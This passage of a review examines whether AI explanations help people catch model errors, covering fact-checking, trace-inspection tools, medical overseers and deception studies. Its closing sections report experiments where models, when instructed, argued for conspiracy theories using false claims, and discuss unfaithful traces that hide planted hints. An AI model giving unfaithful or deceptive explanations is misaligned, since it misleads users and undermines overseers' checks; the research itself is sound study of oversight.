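Whether an explanation lets people check a model's answer also depends on how well it is written. Fok and Weld classed the explanations in an earlier experiment on logical reasoning as unverifiable. But in Cohen and colleagues' study, students who read GPT-5's comments on law school entrance questions did better than GPT-5 alone.

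If Fok and Weld are right, faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to a single decision. The weights of a large linear model are a faithful account of how it reached its output, but nobody could use thousands of numbers to check whether the output is right. Conversely, a person may guess the answer to a puzzle and then work out a proof. The proof is not a faithful account of how they found the answer, but anyone who can follow it can confirm that the answer is correct.

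Fok and Weld's argument covers wrong answers, not hidden influences. If a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but its explanation cites debt, the loan officer can check the debt against bank statements and will find the figure correct. Verifying the explanation then reassures the officer about a biased model. Only an accurate report of the postcode's influence would help. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging or auditing a model, and they limit their claim to people deciding individual cases.

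### Evidence without the model's verdict

If the benefit comes from verification, an overseer might do better with less of the model's explanation and more of the material it is based on. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. To help them, the researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

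The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time. The researchers therefore let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and gave people the rest. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, less often than people were.

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, then rated the less certain sentences. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows the share of correct ratings on the 280 sentences.

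| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with nothing |
| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with nothing |

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict followed the AI whether it was right or wrong. Those who saw only the search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. If we count agreement with the AI's verdict as acceptance, d′, which measures how well raters distinguished correct verdicts from incorrect ones, rises from 0.85 with no help to 1.18 with the quotations. Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference, and neither did two-sided arguments.

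Raters who saw the quotations were 73.3% accurate overall. The paper gives 69.3% for the unaided group, though the figures in the table imply about 67%. The improvement was statistically significant. The complete system, which combined the AI's confident verdicts with the raters' majority vote, also improved. Its accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 91.3% with raters who had seen quotations and 89.3% with unaided raters, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

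In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than raters with no help. So the right amount of explanation may depend on how skilled the overseer is.

People also did better without the AI's explanation of its reasoning in the experiments by Kim and by Si and their colleagues, where sources or Wikipedia passages helped most when shown without one. Nobody measured whether the explanations were faithful in any of the three cases. But even a perfectly faithful report of how the fact-checker reached a wrong verdict might have misled raters if its reasoning sounded sensible.

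*PaperTrail* (2026) reports a study of an interface that breaks an AI's answer about research papers into claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but how much they relied on it did not differ significantly. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect on reliance.

### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length directly. They showed people a question with a language model's answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In the main experiment on length, 179 people each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Most of the questions were too specialised or obscure for participants to answer from their own knowledge.

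The answers came in three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest answers had about nine words and gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The researchers also told the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of their actual confidence.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no reasons. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a difference than no difference, were 25 for the first difference and over 100 for the second. A Bayes factor of 25 is strong evidence that length affects confidence, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is.

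The researchers measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that someone gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons at all. Under the usual assumptions, these correspond to a d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25. The Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that the two do not differ. Around a hundred extra words made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

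Changing the few words that express a model's confidence had a more useful effect. Each model's internal probabilities separated its right and wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60. Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed their data, keeping only responses in which the stated confidence matched the internal probability. People told right answers from wrong ones better in that subset than with ordinary explanations.

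This is some of the better evidence that an accurate report of a model's internal state helps people, although the report covers how sure the model was, not why it chose the answer. The result comes from selecting responses after the experiment, so it would be worth repeating with people who see only matched wording. People became better at sensing when a model was probably wrong, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. An overseer who only has to flag doubtful answers could still benefit.

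No one appears to have directly replicated the length experiment with newer models. The closest comparison from 2026 is the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues. People who read the full reasoning trace discriminated slightly better than people who read a summary, but the difference was less than one standard error. Marusich and colleagues found no evidence that the presence or style of an explanation changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

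Two other studies support the findings of Steyvers and colleagues, but only weakly. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, asked six radiologists to assess 36 lung nodules with help from a model. When the model was wrong, the radiologists' confidence in it tended to rise as it added scores for features of the nodule, and then example images. Six people are too few to settle the question. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used language models as readers, so their study is not evidence about people. They found that written explanations of energy forecasts raised the readers' confidence without improving their accuracy, and they attribute the rise to the presence of text, not its content.

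### Inspecting long reasoning traces

The explanations in most of these experiments take a minute or less to read. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, students took an average of 64.7 seconds to check a worked solution of four to seven steps in plain text. With an interactive diagram, they found more mistakes and took an average of 57.9 seconds, though the difference in time was not statistically significant.

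Reasoning traces can be far longer. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that wrote an average of more than 15,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) per mathematical question. If a token is about three-quarters of a word and people read 240 words a minute, reading one such trace would take over 45 minutes, not counting any checking. Few overseers would spend that long on a single answer, and the formula above suggests they would seldom have reason to.

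Researchers have built tools to reduce this effort. Felder and colleagues used a language model to divide traces into labelled, summarised phases that readers could open to see the original text. In a study with 18 people, participants understood the model's reasoning more accurately with these displays than with the raw text, and found the work less demanding. The researchers make no claim about whether a trace accurately reflects what happens inside the model.

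Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, present a tool called ReasonDiag that also looks for errors. They began by asking nine experienced users to find the mistakes in a trace. Several complained that it was too long or had no summary, and some could not connect its conclusions to their premises because the model kept revising earlier steps. ReasonDiag works in four stages:

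1. It splits the trace into sentences and picks out those that make a checkable claim.
2. A language model identifies which earlier sentences each claim depends on.
3. The tool searches the web for evidence on factual claims, and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises.
4. It marks suspected errors in red and draws lines from them to the later steps that depend on them.

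The researchers tested the error detection on 13 traces, in which people had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. ReasonDiag flagged about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt flagged 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. If a trace had 100 checkable sentences and ten errors, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 sentences, of which eight would contain actual errors. A reader who checked only those 26 would read about a quarter of the checkable sentences but miss two errors.

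Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag on two traces and gave it average ratings of 6.25 out of 7 for locating mistakes and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that ReasonDiag is more effective than reading plain text, but their user study had no group that read plain text and did not measure how many mistakes people found. The ratings are weak evidence of better detection, especially since participants in the exam experiment gave the highest helpfulness ratings to the explanations that led them to accept the most wrong answers.

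ReasonDiag checks whether the written steps are true and follow from one another, so it also can't show whether a trace is faithful. The red lines show which statements appear to depend on a mistake, but nobody deleted or changed a step to see whether the answer would change. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, models often reached the right answer despite a false claim in their reasoning. A trace that leaves out a planted hint could pass every check if its argument is otherwise sound.

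No published experiment seems to have measured both how faithful an explanation is and how long people take to read it, so we don't know whether faithful explanations generally take longer to read. Some can be short, such as "Refused because of postcode", which takes a couple of seconds. But with current reasoning models, the most revealing text is often the longest. Young, for instance, found signs of planted hints far more often in reasoning traces than in final answers. A summary would save readers time, but it could also drop the one sentence that mentions the hint. We don't know how often summaries do this, or how many readers would notice the sentence if it stayed in.

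### Making people think, and paying them to be right

A designer can make it harder to accept an AI's answer without thinking, instead of making the explanation easier to check. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people in the study accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

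That pattern looks at least partly like general suspicion, so these methods should be judged on both kinds of error. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measured both kinds in people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts, and found significant differences in overreliance between only some conditions.

Financial incentives are another way to encourage care. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. An AI gave them advice, but without the kind of explanation that would let them check it. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

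In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask one. In three later experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. The table shows how these stakes affected people with access to AI advice.

| Experiment | Questions declined, no stakes | Questions declined, stakes | Correct, no stakes | Correct, stakes |
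|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes explained once | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Reminder before every question | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Reminder, and advice shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Stakes made people somewhat more accurate, and where people had to ask for advice, stakes made them ask less often. Among those given reminders, for instance, stakes reduced the average from 5.3 of the six questions to 4.5. But people with stakes were still less accurate than people without AI, who got 27% to 33% right in the first two of these experiments. Participants with advice, stakes and reminders would have lost about six cents per question on average, so they would have done better by declining every question.

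However, nobody told participants that the advice was usually wrong, and many may reasonably have expected an AI to know about films. Access to the AI's advice raised their average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when there were no stakes. Someone who is fairly sure an answer is right has little reason to decline, even with money at risk.

The difference between the maze and film experiments fits the cost-benefit account. In the maze experiments, a larger bonus gave people a reason to trace the route and look for a wall. In the film experiments, a cautious participant could only ignore the advice and guess, or decline. Higher stakes may therefore have a larger effect when an explanation gives people something to check, but the film experiments cannot test this because they varied access to advice, not explanations.

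## Whether expert overseers do better

An explanation gives people something to check only if they know enough to check it. Many of the participants so far were laypeople, whereas a hospital or a bank would usually choose an overseer who knows the work. Three kinds of expertise could help, and a person may have one without the others:

- **Knowing the subject** should help an overseer recognise a fault, such as a wrong dose.
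- **Knowing how models fail** should also help with recognition, but of different faults. Someone who has seen a classifier learn to detect the scanner instead of the disease will be suspicious when a map highlights the edge of an X-ray.
- **Knowing how to read the explanation method** should help with extraction. A reader without this knowledge can draw a wrong conclusion from an accurate heatmap.

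None of them helps if the explanation lacks the information. Nearly all the evidence concerns knowledge of the subject, and most of it comes from medicine.

### Medical students and the break-even point

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, according to how likely each was to be right. The student then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time, and divided the points again. About half the students also saw GPT-4o's explanation. The table shows the average final probability students gave to the right drug, over 3,855 decisions.

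| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Change in percentage points | +6.3 | −4.9 |

Whether explanations help on balance depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is p, the gain and the loss cancel when

p × 6.3 = (1 − p) × 4.9

which gives p = 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%. With an AI that was right 73% of the time, explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall. The break-even point is not precise. In another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, the same researchers report a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would put it at 52%. The calculation also assumes that students would react to explanations in the same way if the AI were less accurate.

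Explanations can make a model's errors harder to catch even when the model is above the break-even point. GPT-4o was more accurate than the students, who scored 61.7% on a preliminary test, so anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their average. Even with explanations, they averaged only 70% to 72%, slightly less than they would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

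Khanna and colleagues also argue that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. They found that explanations increased the size of students' revisions more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. But students who already agree with right advice have little to revise. If we treat the averages in the table as rates of accepting and correcting advice, discrimination (d′) rises from 0.08 without explanations to 0.21 with them, a difference of about one and a half standard errors. This understates what students noticed, since a student could doubt the AI's drug and still choose another wrong one. But there is no sign here that explanations harmed discrimination, and their main effect was to make students more willing to follow the AI.

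### Students who already had the right answer

The students answered before seeing the advice, so Khanna and colleagues could look separately at the cases where a student's first choice was right. In those cases, the student knew enough to catch the AI's mistake.

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Final accuracy, no explanation | Final accuracy, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
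| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Knowing the answer protected students only a little from wrong advice. Students who had already written down the right drug gave it only 35.7% on average after the AI disagreed, and an explanation lowered this to 21.3%.

The researchers also divided students by how accurate and how confident their first answers were. The last column is calculated from the other two.

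| Students | Gain when AI right | Loss when AI wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, more confident | 5.0 | 5.9 | 54% |
| More accurate, less confident | 3.6 | 12.4 | 78% |
| Less accurate, more confident | 14.9 | 3.7 | 20% |
| Less accurate, less confident | 4.8 | 3.0 | 38% |

The paper calls the students in the second row "humble experts". Their break-even point is higher than GPT-4o's accuracy, so explanations did them slightly more harm than good. But they are just the students in the better half of the sample, and the differences between the groups are uncertain. In the statistical model, the extra harm to more accurate students when the AI was wrong was about one and a half standard errors from zero. These students also had more accuracy to lose. After reading an explanation of wrong advice, they still gave the right drug 10.0% to 12.5%, against 4.9% to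 7.6% for the less accurate students.

Khanna and colleagues recommend giving explanations only to less competent doctors. They estimate that this would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 points if every doctor received explanations. But the 4.7-point gain applies only to the half of doctors who would get explanations. Averaged over all doctors, the gain would be about 2.3 points, which is smaller than the gain from giving explanations to everyone.

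### Wrong explanations and wrong advice

GPT-4o's explanations may have misled the students because they contained true statements about the patient. Researchers have to rate the explanation separately from the advice to see how much this effect matters.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested AI explanations with 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came alone, with a saliency map, with a text explanation, or with both. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. Correctness is not the same as faithfulness, as the researchers point out, since a true statement about an X-ray may have played no part in the AI's suggestion.

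Averaged over all the cases, no type of explanation made a significant difference. The effects appeared when the researchers separated right from wrong advice and more correct from less correct explanations:

- When the advice was wrong and the explanation contained mistakes, the mistakes could give the AI away.
- When the advice was wrong but the explanation was largely correct, readers with a text explanation were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than readers with none.
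- When the advice was right but the explanation contained mistakes, saliency maps and combined explanations tended to put people off a correct finding. Text did so less.
- When both were right, explanations tended to support the correct decision.

Participants therefore seem to have checked what the explanations said and acted on it. This helped when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. In those cases, people who saw text and a saliency map together were more accurate than people who saw no explanation, by either 4.3 or 6.3 points (the paper gives both figures). When the explanation and the advice differed in quality, saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The gain from combined explanations stayed significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, but some of the other results did not.

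Text explanations alone were the least useful for catching errors. When the advice was wrong, people who read only text were 7.3 points less accurate than people who also saw a saliency map. Yet participants liked text best. They thought the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both used the same classifier.

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues compared experts with non-experts at identifying birds in *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a comparison Kayser and colleagues did not make. They used a short quiz to sort 69 people into 41 experts and 28 non-experts. Each person identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and a one-line description of the bird. Half the answers were wrong, and half the descriptions did not fit the species the AI named.

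Experts who had identified a bird correctly were more likely than non-experts to keep their answer when the AI disagreed. The experts' accuracy rose from 48% alone to 57% with the AI, which was better than the AI's 50%. But whether the description was correct had no significant effect on how often people resisted wrong advice, and the experiment had no group without explanations, so the experts may have just relied on their own judgment.

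Non-experts were right 48.8% of the time with correct descriptions and 42.9% with incorrect ones. The 28 people made 168 judgements in each condition, so the difference is ten judgements, or about one standard error. This is consistent with non-experts being unable to tell which descriptions were wrong, but the evidence is weak.

### Practising doctors and radiologists

Medical students have less experience than most people who would oversee a clinical AI. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 153 primary care doctors and 623 laypeople. The laypeople decided whether moles were cancerous, with help from an AI that was right on ten of every twelve images. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

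| What laypeople saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| The same, with an explanation by GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so its break-even point is about 58%. That is higher than the medical students' 44%, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to expertise.

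The doctors' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation came with wrong advice, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department. But they had a much harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without the AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy by 21 points. The doctors are better compared with 320 medical students, who did the same task and deferred to wrong advice more often. This suggests that experience protects people, although doctors and students differ in other ways, such as age.

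Even so, something other than explanations seems to have protected the doctors. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that doctors did best with the prediction alone, and that written explanations raised their accuracy the least. Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion. In line with this, doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own. But answering first is not enough, since all of Khanna and colleagues' students did so and many still abandoned a right answer.

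Radiologists benefited more from explanations in a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. Some worked alone, and others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

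The researchers conclude that GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 don't support this. The first two columns show how often they did so when GPT-4's diagnosis was right, split by whether its explanation was also correct.

| What radiologists saw | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, flawed explanation | Wrong diagnosis |
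|---|---|---|---|
| Brief output | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw its reasoning as when they saw only the brief output. Those who saw the reasoning did better partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps (80% of cases) than when it didn't (75%). They still did better after the researchers adjusted for this, apparently because they accepted more of the right diagnoses. They followed right diagnoses even when the explanation contained mistakes, perhaps because they could confirm the diagnosis from the scans.

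When GPT-4 gave a list of five diagnoses, radiologists followed most of its wrong first choices, so experience doesn't guarantee that people will resist wrong advice. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and only four with step-by-step reasoning, so some mistakes may have been easier to spot. The step-by-step text also may not show how GPT-4 reached its diagnosis. In the published example, the diagnosis comes before the reasons, as in a post-hoc explanation.

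### Knowing how models and explanations work

Subject knowledge may not help when the fault lies in how the model works. Michigan Engineering notes that heatmaps did not help the clinicians in the pneumonia trial recover from the biased model's advice. This may be because few of them knew that a classifier can base a diagnosis on a patient's age.

There is little evidence on whether expert overseers do better. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' testers recommended a biased classifier despite having machine learning experience. Kim and colleagues' interviews did not test whether people who doubted ChatGPT's account of itself found more errors.

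Programmers know their subject and often know something about models too. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Barke and colleagues in which experienced programmers could find and correct errors in AI-written code, while novices often struggled. Programmers can check code by running it, so they may not need an explanation.

A doctor might learn to read an explanation method more easily if it used medical conventions. *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023) tested this with seven medical students who judged an AI's diagnoses of heart murmurs. The students trusted diagrams like those used in medicine more than saliency maps. One said that on seeing the expected rise and fall in a murmur, "I trust the AI diagnosis is correct". The AI was right in every case, so we don't know whether the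 students would have trusted a familiar diagram of a wrong diagnosis.

Examples may avoid some of this difficulty, because doctors already know how to compare X-rays. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that medical experts who saw examples as explanations could predict an AI's diagnoses of collapsed lungs, and approved its decisions more often when it was right. But doctors could have shown the same preference by ignoring the examples and reading the X-rays themselves.

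### Checking the content or accepting what looks familiar

One view is that experts catch mistakes other people miss because they can check an explanation's content. The opposing view is that experts accept an explanation when it matches what they already believe. In Han and colleagues' study, for example, experts favoured classifiers whose maps marked the right area, even after a score indicated that the maps were unreliable.

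The X-ray results suggest that both can happen for the same reason. A doctor who confirms that a statement in the explanation is true may take this as support for the diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong and the statement played no part in producing it, the check has made the doctor more confident for no good reason. Checking an explanation's content exposes an error only if the error appears in that content, for example as a misread shadow.

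A more faithful explanation should help an expert most when the model's diagnosis is wrong. If the model misread a shadow on a scan, a faithful explanation would mention the shadow, and a radiologist could look at it and disagree. An unfaithful explanation could mention only true facts that fit the diagnosis. A layperson would gain less from the faithful version, because they could not tell whether the shadow had been misread. This prediction is untested, since none of the medical experiments compared more and less faithful explanations of the same wrong diagnosis.

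People's tendency to accept explanations that match their beliefs can't explain everything either. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, explanations were most harmful when they contradicted a student's correct answer. Less confident students seem to have been open to any good argument, which is a different weakness from accepting only what they already believed, and one that may be less common among experienced doctors. Palod and colleagues' exam experiment hints at a similar problem outside medicine, because people who already knew the answer to a question judged most accurately when they saw no explanation.

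### What people learn from wrong explanations

Overseers also acquire some of their expertise on the job, and an AI's explanations may be part of what they learn from. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer and colleagues tested what happens when those explanations are wrong but the AI's answers are right. They asked 160 people to tell three architectural styles apart: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then twelve with one of four kinds of support, then six more alone. There were 40 people in each group, who saw:

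- no AI support
- the AI's answer only
- the AI's answer and a correct explanation
- the AI's answer and an incorrect explanation

GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The incorrect ones pointed to features visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style, so looking at the building would not expose the mistake. People could open a description of each style to check, but incorrect explanations still made them less accurate while they worked with the AI. They also did worse on the last six buildings, without the AI, and described the styles less well.

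Every answer this AI gave was right, so an overseer who judged it by its answers would have found nothing wrong. But its explanations damaged the knowledge that people would need to catch a later mistake. These participants were beginners, and an architect would probably have rejected the explanations at once.

Beginners in medicine may be vulnerable too. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. When the explanations were misleading, students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so they would have had little idea which diagnoses to recheck.

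## Explanations that persuade or deceive

A model may give students a wrong explanation because it is mistaken, because someone told it to argue for a conclusion, or because its training rewarded whatever won people's approval. Explanations of the last two kinds can be harder to catch than ordinary mistakes, because the same instructions or training can remove the contradictions and odd details that would reveal an error.

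### True statements and true reasons

An explanation can be faithful or accurate about the facts of a case without being both, as these hypothetical explanations for refusing a loan show.

| Explanation | What happened | Accurate | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refused because of postcode" | The model relied on the correct postcode | Yes | Yes |
| "Refused because income is £12,000" | The model relied on this figure, but the income is £21,000 | No | Yes |
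| "Refused because debt is high" | The debt is high, but the model ignored it | Yes | No |
| "Refused because of a past default" | There was no default, and the model ignored credit history | No | No |

A loan officer with the applicant's records could catch both inaccurate explanations, but not the one about debt. Experiments on deception mostly vary accuracy, so their results may not apply to faithfulness.

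### Honest and deceptive explanations of headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. Some saw only the label, while others also saw a reason from GPT-3, an early language model. Everyone received both honest feedback, which matched the facts, and deceptive feedback, which contradicted them. The table shows how deceptive feedback changed belief, in points on the rating scale.

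| Headline | Deceptive label alone | Further change with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True | −1.72 | −0.72 |

Most of the deceptive feedback's effect came from the labels alone. Explanations increased the labels' effect by 45% for false headlines and 42% for true ones. The figures appear to compare deceptive feedback with honest feedback, so they don't show how far people moved from their first ratings. The researchers also used only explanations that had passed a quality filter, and GPT-3's typical output might have been less persuasive.

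Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison. They suggest the reason is that false claims are more novel or more emotional. A simpler possibility is that honest feedback often agreed with what people already thought, which left less room for their ratings to change. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point, but down by three.

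They also examined whether bad logic helped people spot deceptive explanations. They called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. For the invented headline "Mayor opens bridge on Monday", the explanation "False, because the bridge opened on Thursday" is valid because, if true, it would prove the headline false. "False, because the bridge cost too much" is invalid because the mayor could have opened an expensive bridge on Monday.

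People believed false headlines less after an invalid deceptive explanation than after a valid one, by 0.35 points. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could help protect them. But people also believed true headlines less after invalid explanations, by a similar 0.31 points, though this difference was not statistically significant. Lower belief in a true headline means the deception worked better. So the results are weak evidence that readers noticed the faulty logic, especially as they come from only 28 headlines.

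People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely than others to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated their knowledge. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference.

The honest explanations in this experiment were accurate, but they were no more faithful than the deceptive ones. The researchers chose each label and had GPT-3 justify it, so a faithful explanation of any label would have disclosed that the researchers chose it. That disclosure would have given readers good reason to ignore the AI, but it would not have helped them tell true headlines from false ones.

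### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A model has more chances to persuade someone in a conversation than in a single explanation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

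| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In every row except the third, the researchers allowed the models to lie, and the truth had no consistent advantage. In the first experiment, people even rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). But belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one.

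People were also more cautious about what they would repeat. In the last experiment, they wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to post against it rose by 22 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the proportion willing to post in favour rose by about nine points, which was not quite statistically significant. So some people who came to believe a false claim did not act on it publicly.

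### Telling the model to be accurate

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds, while its arguments against the theories stayed about as effective as before. The share of false claims in its arguments for a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to refusals. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But the instruction also weakened GPT-4o's arguments when it complied. Its effect was then about 7.6 points instead of 11.9, or 64% of the usual effect. On these figures, weaker arguments account for a little over half of the reduction and refusals for the rest.

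A gain of 7.6 points from mostly accurate claims is still worrying. Even without the instruction, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the theories by about 11 points. A model can mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, and a reader who checks each statement will find nothing wrong. In some of the medical explanations, true statements about a patient similarly made a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

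The instruction also doesn't protect against someone who wants to mislead, since that person would leave it out, so developers would have to build the restraint into the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly had such restraint. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it promoted it in only 21% of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points. The other three models in that experiment complied at least 88% of the time, and between 41% and 89% of their claims for the theories were false.

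None of this made the models more faithful. The accuracy instruction covered claims about the world, so GPT-4o did not have to reveal that the researchers had told it to persuade. A faithful explanation of why it was arguing its case would have included that instruction.

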